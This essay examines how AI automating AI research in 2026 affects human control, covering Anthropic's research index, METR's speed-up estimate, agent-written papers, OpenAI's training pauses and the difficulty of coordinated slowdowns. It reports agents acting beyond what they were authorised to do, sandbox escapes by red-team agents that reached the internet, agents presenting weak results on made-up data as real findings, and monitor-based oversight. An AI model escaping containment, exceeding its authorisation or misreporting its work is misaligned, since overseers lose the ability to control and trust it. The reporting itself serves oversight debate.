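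People's ownership may not last, however. Suppose people own everything at first, but in each round of investment 1 per cent of their share passes to businesses that AIs control in practice. After 69 rounds, people own half. If a round takes a year, several generations of politicians have time to deal with the change. If a round takes a month, as it might in the fast-growing economy that Hanson described, people's share falls to half in less than six years.

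British landowners went through something like this. At the start of the Industrial Revolution they owned most of the country's wealth and dominated Parliament. The new fortunes came mainly from factories, railways and trade, and over the next century or so the landowners lost their dominance without a revolution. Many of their families stayed rich, which suggests that people could lose control of the future and still live very comfortably for a long time.

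A law barring AIs from owning property would keep ownership with humans on paper. It would do less to keep them in control, because shareholders depend on managers to tell them what a company is doing. If the managers are AIs that work faster than any shareholder can read, an annual vote lets the owners replace the board but gives them little control over what the company does between votes.

Votes have a related weakness, because an election changes a government only if officials, police officers and soldiers carry out the result. These have usually been people with families and opinions of their own, so a leader who wanted to ignore an election had to persuade enough of them to go along. AI systems could do these jobs and obey whoever controlled them, so a leader might no longer need that cooperation.

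This does not show that voting would fail. Norway was a stable democracy before it discovered oil, and it stayed one even though oil money made its government less dependent on taxpayers. Many governments that grew rich on oil without such institutions have never been very accountable. The contrast suggests that institutions that start strong can outlast the dependence that helped create them, at least for some decades. But Norway still needed its people to staff its hospitals and army, so its example doesn't show whether democracy would last if a government didn't need its people at all.

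Narayanan and Kapoor would probably dispute an earlier step. They expect automation to lower the value of the work AI takes over, so that people move to other work, much of it specifying what AI should do and supervising it. If firms still need supervisors, people keep some bargaining power. The disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is mostly about whether supervision stays worth paying for. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market demand for it because poorly controlled AI makes costly errors. That seems right while the errors are common and easy to see. It is less certain for an AI that rarely makes mistakes its customers can detect, because supervisors still cost money and slow the work down.

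Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people. People may delegate many decisions and still keep the right to overrule the AI, the means to replace it and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss of control becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain it. This suggests testing, at any stage, whether a country could take a task back from AI the next year and what that would require. A tax office that dismissed its human staff ten years ago and can no longer read its own software would fail this test, even if the minister still had the legal power to turn the software off.

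### A century of decisions in ten years

Both the optimistic and the pessimistic accounts assume that institutions move slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor find this mostly reassuring because slow adoption gives people time. Forethought sees it as the main danger, arguing that events would outpace adoption.

Forethought notes that total human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. On trends up to early 2025, the cost of running AI was falling to about a tenth each year, while the computing power available to run it was growing about two and a half times. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 every year. If that growth continued once AIs were doing as much research as humans, Forethought expects they would produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

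It illustrates the pace by compressing the past century in the same way. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a much riskier course if forced to decide within 24 hours.

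A tenfold acceleration of history would be difficult to manage because not everything would speed up. People would not think ten times faster, and elections and court cases have fixed timetables. Forethought compares the result to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help a great deal, but people would still have to read the advice and agree on what to do. Some research, such as drug trials and large physics experiments, would also stay slow.

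Many of the decisions would be hard to reverse. A government might have to decide who may claim resources in space, whether digital minds have rights, or who may control a superintelligence. If one company or state gained a large enough lead, it could make its choice permanent while others were still debating. Forethought therefore argues that the outcome depends on more than whether the first superintelligence has the right goals. An AI that did exactly as its owners asked would leave these questions open, and the owners might answer them badly.

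This is hard to reconcile with the indifference claim. Human behaviour during the explosion would have larger and longer-lasting effects than at almost any other time, even though people would have little chance to think about it. But the argument assumes that somebody can still give the AI instructions. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody could, people would never face the choices Forethought worries about.

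Forethought recommends making as many decisions as possible in advance. AI could help with some of them later, but an agreement to share power has to come first, presumably because a country that knows it has already won has little reason to sign one. Forethought also proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across several democratic countries, so that no single government or company controls them all. Factories and power lines take years to build, so where people build them now will determine who has bargaining power if progress later speeds up.

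## 2026: human decisions while AI research was being automated

The time people have for such decisions depends partly on how much AI research still requires human work. Outsiders mostly had to guess at this until September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of how much of their own research AI was doing. OpenAI had already stopped some of its training by then because it thought the work had become unsafe, and it did so again later that month.

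### How much of the research AI leads

On 17 September Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. That figure, for August, was up from less than 1 per cent in February. The rating scale comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, and Raj explains it in *AI is now building AI*. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 3 it does large parts of the work under close human direction. At level 4, where it "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it works without human involvement. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research had reached level 3 or higher, but Claude had not reached level 5 in any area the company measured.

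Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 pieces of work sampled from July's internal records, Slack messages and other documents. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then chose the level. Anthropic was therefore using its own product to grade that product's contribution, and an outside rater might have chosen different levels.

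The scale may also make the rise look more sudden than it was. Suppose "most of the task" means three-quarters of it, and AI could do 70 per cent of a typical task in February and 80 per cent in August. The task moves up to level 4, although AI has taken over only another tenth of it. If many tasks pass the three-quarters mark in the same few months, the index rises sharply even though the AI is improving gradually.

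Supervision can also involve less human review than the word suggests. In August about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* describes a monitor that screens every action beforehand and that blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system checks the work afterwards. Raj reports that it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, go to a person. The researchers who assign the tasks presumably look at the results as well. But no staff could read more than a small fraction of what 30,000 agents do, so people depend on software to flag what they should check.

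Anthropic's managers still decide how its computing power is used. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research, or 12 per cent of the part that AI itself was using for research. The Business Times also reports that the company counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. These shares are a poor measure of effort because safety research often needs less computing power than training does. But the allocation is a human choice that could affect what later models are like and how soon they arrive.

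OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's index, describes a similar change using different measures. OpenAI announced it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked in the research organisation. Before June, people still worked more hours in total than agents did.

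The staff were also changing how they worked together. Several teams had held regular sessions to help researchers with failed experiments, but attendance fell as agents became good at solving such problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This reorganisation seems to have taken months, whereas factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

OpenAI's agents still needed a good deal of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

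Both measurements are hard to interpret. An intervention might be a one-line correction or a complete rescue, and many of the successful long tasks needed no intervention. The planning figure measures the amount of text, but a researcher can abandon a project in one sentence, while the code for it may run to thousands of lines. If agents began to make such decisions, they could take control of the research with hardly any change in the figure.

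### Two papers that the experts rejected

Agents are already good at reproducing other people's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems scored about 20 per cent in 2024 and close to the maximum fifteen months later.

Original research is harder to test because there is no known answer to compare with. To address this, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. For each question, they gave an agent six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional credit to spend on experiments, its own computer and web access. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's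 papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help and proposed approaches much like those the human authors had chosen. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, got weak negative results, and presented them as real findings. One paper scored 2 out of 6 overall and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

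Part of the problem was that the agents used their time and money poorly. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. They finished with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use it.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to what they already had.

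The AI reviewers judged the work roughly correctly, but the agents failed to act on their judgments. This complicates Chen and colleagues' finding that self-improving systems do worst when they have to judge their own results. The evidence is weak, though, because a reviewer that rejects every paper would also have been right about these two.

Two papers are a very small sample. The human graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach after months on the same question. The team also includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who had argued for years that such limits matter. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They also published what they could of the material so that other experts can judge it. They plan to try newer models, and their result could soon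 be out of date.

A laboratory could tolerate a high failure rate if it could find the successes quickly. If each attempt costs $3,000 and one in a hundred is good, a good paper costs $300,000, which a leading AI company can easily afford. But if an expert needs two days to judge each attempt, finding the good one takes 200 working days. Research would then go no faster than people can judge the results, even if agents did nearly all of it.

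This also explains how Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's research while agents failed at both of these projects. Anthropic rated tasks, and somebody had presumably already decided that most of them were worth doing. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a whole project, in which the agent had to decide for itself what was worth doing.

### Twice as fast with people in the loop

AI can speed up research while people still do part of the work. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR had access to the company's internal data from mid-August to late October. In an assessment published on 5 November, it concluded that the public version of Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration.

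Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's main figures. On Anthropic's own index of test results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall range, which allows for more kinds of error, was 1.3 to 3.

The speed-up added 0.9 to an old pace of 1. If METR's rough guess that AI caused 80 per cent of the speed-up is right, AI added about 0.7, and by itself would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is still less than double, so METR and Anthropic may disagree less about AI's contribution than they seem to.

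In informal polls on Slack, a few of Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures, saying that the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. They could be right even if the company's progress has only doubled. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude was producing code so quickly that human code review had become the constraint. If AI makes half of a project go twelve times as fast and the other half goes at its old speed, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast, and the other half takes 92 per cent of the time.

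The people who do that remaining half have a lot of influence over the pace, which is also why the company has a lot to gain from automating their work next.

METR thought it might have overstated the acceleration. Its measure covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI may have improved less at others. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. But METR also warned that the pace could increase further as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic's researchers still used Claude mainly as an assistant. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though staff had told it of "signs of life".

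A doubling is compatible with September's estimate that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself. The doubling did not require training compute to grow faster, but growth at a steady rate still requires more chips every year. Nobody has yet seen what happens to the pace when the supply of chips stops growing.

The doubled pace of progress matters to anyone trying to respond, whether or not it sustains itself. If a regulator needs two years to write a rule about models like today's, AI would make what used to be four years of progress before the rule came into force. Everyone outside the laboratory would have half as long to react, even if people stayed involved in every step of the research.

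### Supplies that kept arriving

METR also looked for shortages that might slow Anthropic down. It saw no convincing evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments within the next twelve months. It added that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed something. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion in June. According to The Decoder, the company sketched three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because energy or chips run short. Anthropic thought this unlikely because it had seen no sign of progress levelling off so far.

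These judgements are partly forecasts of what other people will do. Chips will keep arriving only if factories make them, lenders finance them, power companies connect the data centres and governments allow all of this. METR's finding suggests that Anthropic's suppliers are unlikely to hold it back over the next year, but it doesn't show that they couldn't.

If supplies grow smoothly, someone who knows a lot about chip factories and electricity grids will forecast next year's AI only slightly better than someone who assumes the trend continues. This gives some support to the explanatory reading of the indifference claim over a short period, but none to the causal reading, because a blockade, a strike or a collapse in lending would still change the result.

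Twelve months is also a short time for this purpose because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, a shortage of electricity or capital could still restrict computing power later. OpenAI wrote that computing power limits its progress and may do so more as other bottlenecks ease. Its researchers were running more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since its records began in January 2025. But the company noted that it also had far more computing power than in 2025, and it could not say how much of the increase in experiments came from the agents.

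In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing an initial public offering that ETV Bharat said could be the largest ever. Going public gives thousands of investors some influence over how fast a company can grow. They could use it to demand caution, but they might equally demand speed, in which case they would be shaping the course of AI by accelerating it.

### What OpenAI's pauses stopped

OpenAI's own decisions interrupted its research more than any shortage did. The company paused training twice in 2026, each time after its agents had done things it had not authorised.

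The first began after 20 July, when OpenAI shut down the isolated software environments in which it trained its models. It restored them with many new restrictions. It then stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and learns from the results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing, but the company's largest planned run remained on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as saying it wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of the models' good behaviour before going ahead.

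OpenAI accepted losses to meet the new security standards. In its statement that month, it wrote that doing so had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not give an amount, and a company has reason to stress what it gives up for safety. But the computing used for training did fall sharply while teams rebuilt their work inside the new environments. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing for Astra, OpenAI's most advanced line of models, went to runs meant to test the safety and security improvements.

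On 7 August OpenAI added another restriction, allowing staff to run Astra only in more secure environments. It did so because early evidence suggested that Astra might be good enough at hacking to reach the company's "critical" level of risk. The figures OpenAI published for the following week are probably the best available evidence of how restricting one model affects a laboratory.

Computing power for Astra-type models fell by 59.2 per cent during that week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. This implies that Astra-type models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in this kind of training, and that the total fell by only 2 or 3 per cent.

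The restriction therefore changed what the computers did without leaving many of them idle. That may be what a safety rule should do, since this one was meant to keep a potentially dangerous model somewhere more secure. But it would be a weak way to slow AI progress in general, because researchers who lost access to Astra found other uses for the chips, and some of what they learned from smaller models would presumably help them with Astra later. OpenAI similarly wrote that debates about the pace of AI should also consider what happens to computing power once a rule frees it.

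The second pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September. Eleven days later, on 1 October, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of them. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company had barred internet access for the training of its leading models. OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed until 23 October, so people outside the company had no official word of it for three weeks.

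Before it resumed training, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of the restricted environments, and they found some. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of agents that used previously unknown flaws in open-source software to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network. It said it had found no easy route to the internet that would let agents hide their activity from its monitors.

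This was probably a better search than human staff could have made in eleven days. It also made the decision to restart depend on how hard AI agents had looked and how fully they had reported their findings. OpenAI expects AI to do most of its security work before long, including defence against other AIs. In *AI 2027*, people lose control by relying on advice from a system they can no longer check. Nothing suggests that this happened at OpenAI, where people could test each flaw an agent reported, but they had no equally good way to know which flaws the agents had missed. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, said on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, which suggests that further review was useful.

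### What a pause of eleven days can prove

The pauses show that people could still stop the training of the most advanced AI in 2026. Managers ordered the training to stop, and it did. They also chose when to restart and changed the conditions under which the next models would learn. Those conditions may matter more than the lost days, since a rule against internet access lasts longer than a pause and could affect what the models can do.

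None of this contradicts the indifference claim, which allows for human influence at this early stage. A pause would count against the claim only if it came when AI was doing most of the work of improving itself and could manage without the people who ordered the pause. In 2026, researchers still chose the questions, and agents needed help with an afternoon's work.

The pauses were also short, lasting 25 days in total, or about 7 per cent of a year. A laboratory that worked twice as fast as it had the year before, but shut down completely for 25 days, would still make about 1.9 times as much progress over the year. OpenAI never shut down completely, so if its research had sped up as much as Anthropic's, the pauses would have cancelled only a small part of the gain.

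Short pauses can be useful, but the right length depends on what the pause is for. Days or weeks may be enough to repair software, and eleven days may have been enough for a company to fix a security hole it had found. No company has tried pausing for even a year, and nobody knows whether ten years would be enough to learn how to give an AI reliable goals.

Their timing is a more serious weakness. OpenAI stopped after its agents had gone too far, and it could stop because it still controlled the computers they were running on. Learning from accidents has made aeroplanes and power stations much safer, and it may work for AI as long as the accidents are small. It would fail the first time an AI escaped and could not be brought back. The restriction on Astra is more encouraging because the company acted on early evidence of what the model might be able to do.

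OpenAI also decided for itself what counted as a pause, which work could continue and when the danger had passed. Humans were still in control, but they were the managers of one company. Other people could influence them only indirectly, by complaining, resigning, taking their business away or threatening new laws.

### Who would slow down first

Competitors make a long pause much harder than a short one. Suppose Company A is two months ahead of Company B. If A stops for two weeks, it stays ahead, and the world's most advanced AI arrives two weeks later than it would have. If A stops for six months, B passes it after two, so the most advanced AI arrives only two months late and B builds it. Without cooperation, A can delay the field by no more than its own lead.

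According to The Next Web, Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and proposed a system that would let several laboratories in different countries slow down together and check on one another. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Any company can use it to justify continuing, and it assumes that competitors would continue at full speed. That depends on their managers, investors and governments, who might become more cautious after seeing the leader stop.

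OpenAI's leaders were thinking about rivals even during their first pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the urgency of preparing "for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". In September, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and that the benefits of automated research did not justify pursuing a rapid version of it. It nevertheless aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

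On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for government regulation and asking the industry to support a wider slowdown. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the replies. President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, argued that companies would set a safe pace by themselves. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said laboratories should rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

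Trump's refusal does not show that politics cannot slow AI down, because he decided not to use the power he had. The American government could have made a pause compulsory for several of the leading companies at once, which would have removed much of the problem that A and B face. Its decision to let the companies police themselves may have affected the pace of AI more than anything OpenAI did. In that sense, the decision is an example of society shaping the outcome, though critics of the indifference claim seldom mention examples of this kind.

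A national rule would not have bound foreign rivals, so they could have caught up with America, just as competitors catch up with Company A during a long pause. How much this matters depends on how far behind those rivals are and whether they would also agree to slow down. Amodei and his opponents could agree on the facts about the technology and still disagree about that.

Anthropic did not visibly slow down. METR's study covered the weeks before and after Amodei's essay and found no sign that anything was about to hold the company back. Six or seven weeks is too short to judge whether the essay changed anything. Anthropic also held that companies should slow down together, so its own speed is weak evidence of whether Amodei meant what he wrote. But it does suggest that a chief executive who wants the whole industry to slow down may be unwilling or unable to make his own company do so first.

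Any joint slowdown would need a way to see how fast each company was moving. Anthropic promised to keep publishing its index and to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees' access. OpenAI said the law should require companies, including OpenAI, to publicly report their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

METR's study shows how difficult this could be. Its full report to Anthropic was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative before publication. METR said the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than it thought ideal. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses but depends on them for access.

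Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety commitments, defended the cuts. He said the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right that the details would help competitors, but legislators need the same information to decide whether to slow AI down.
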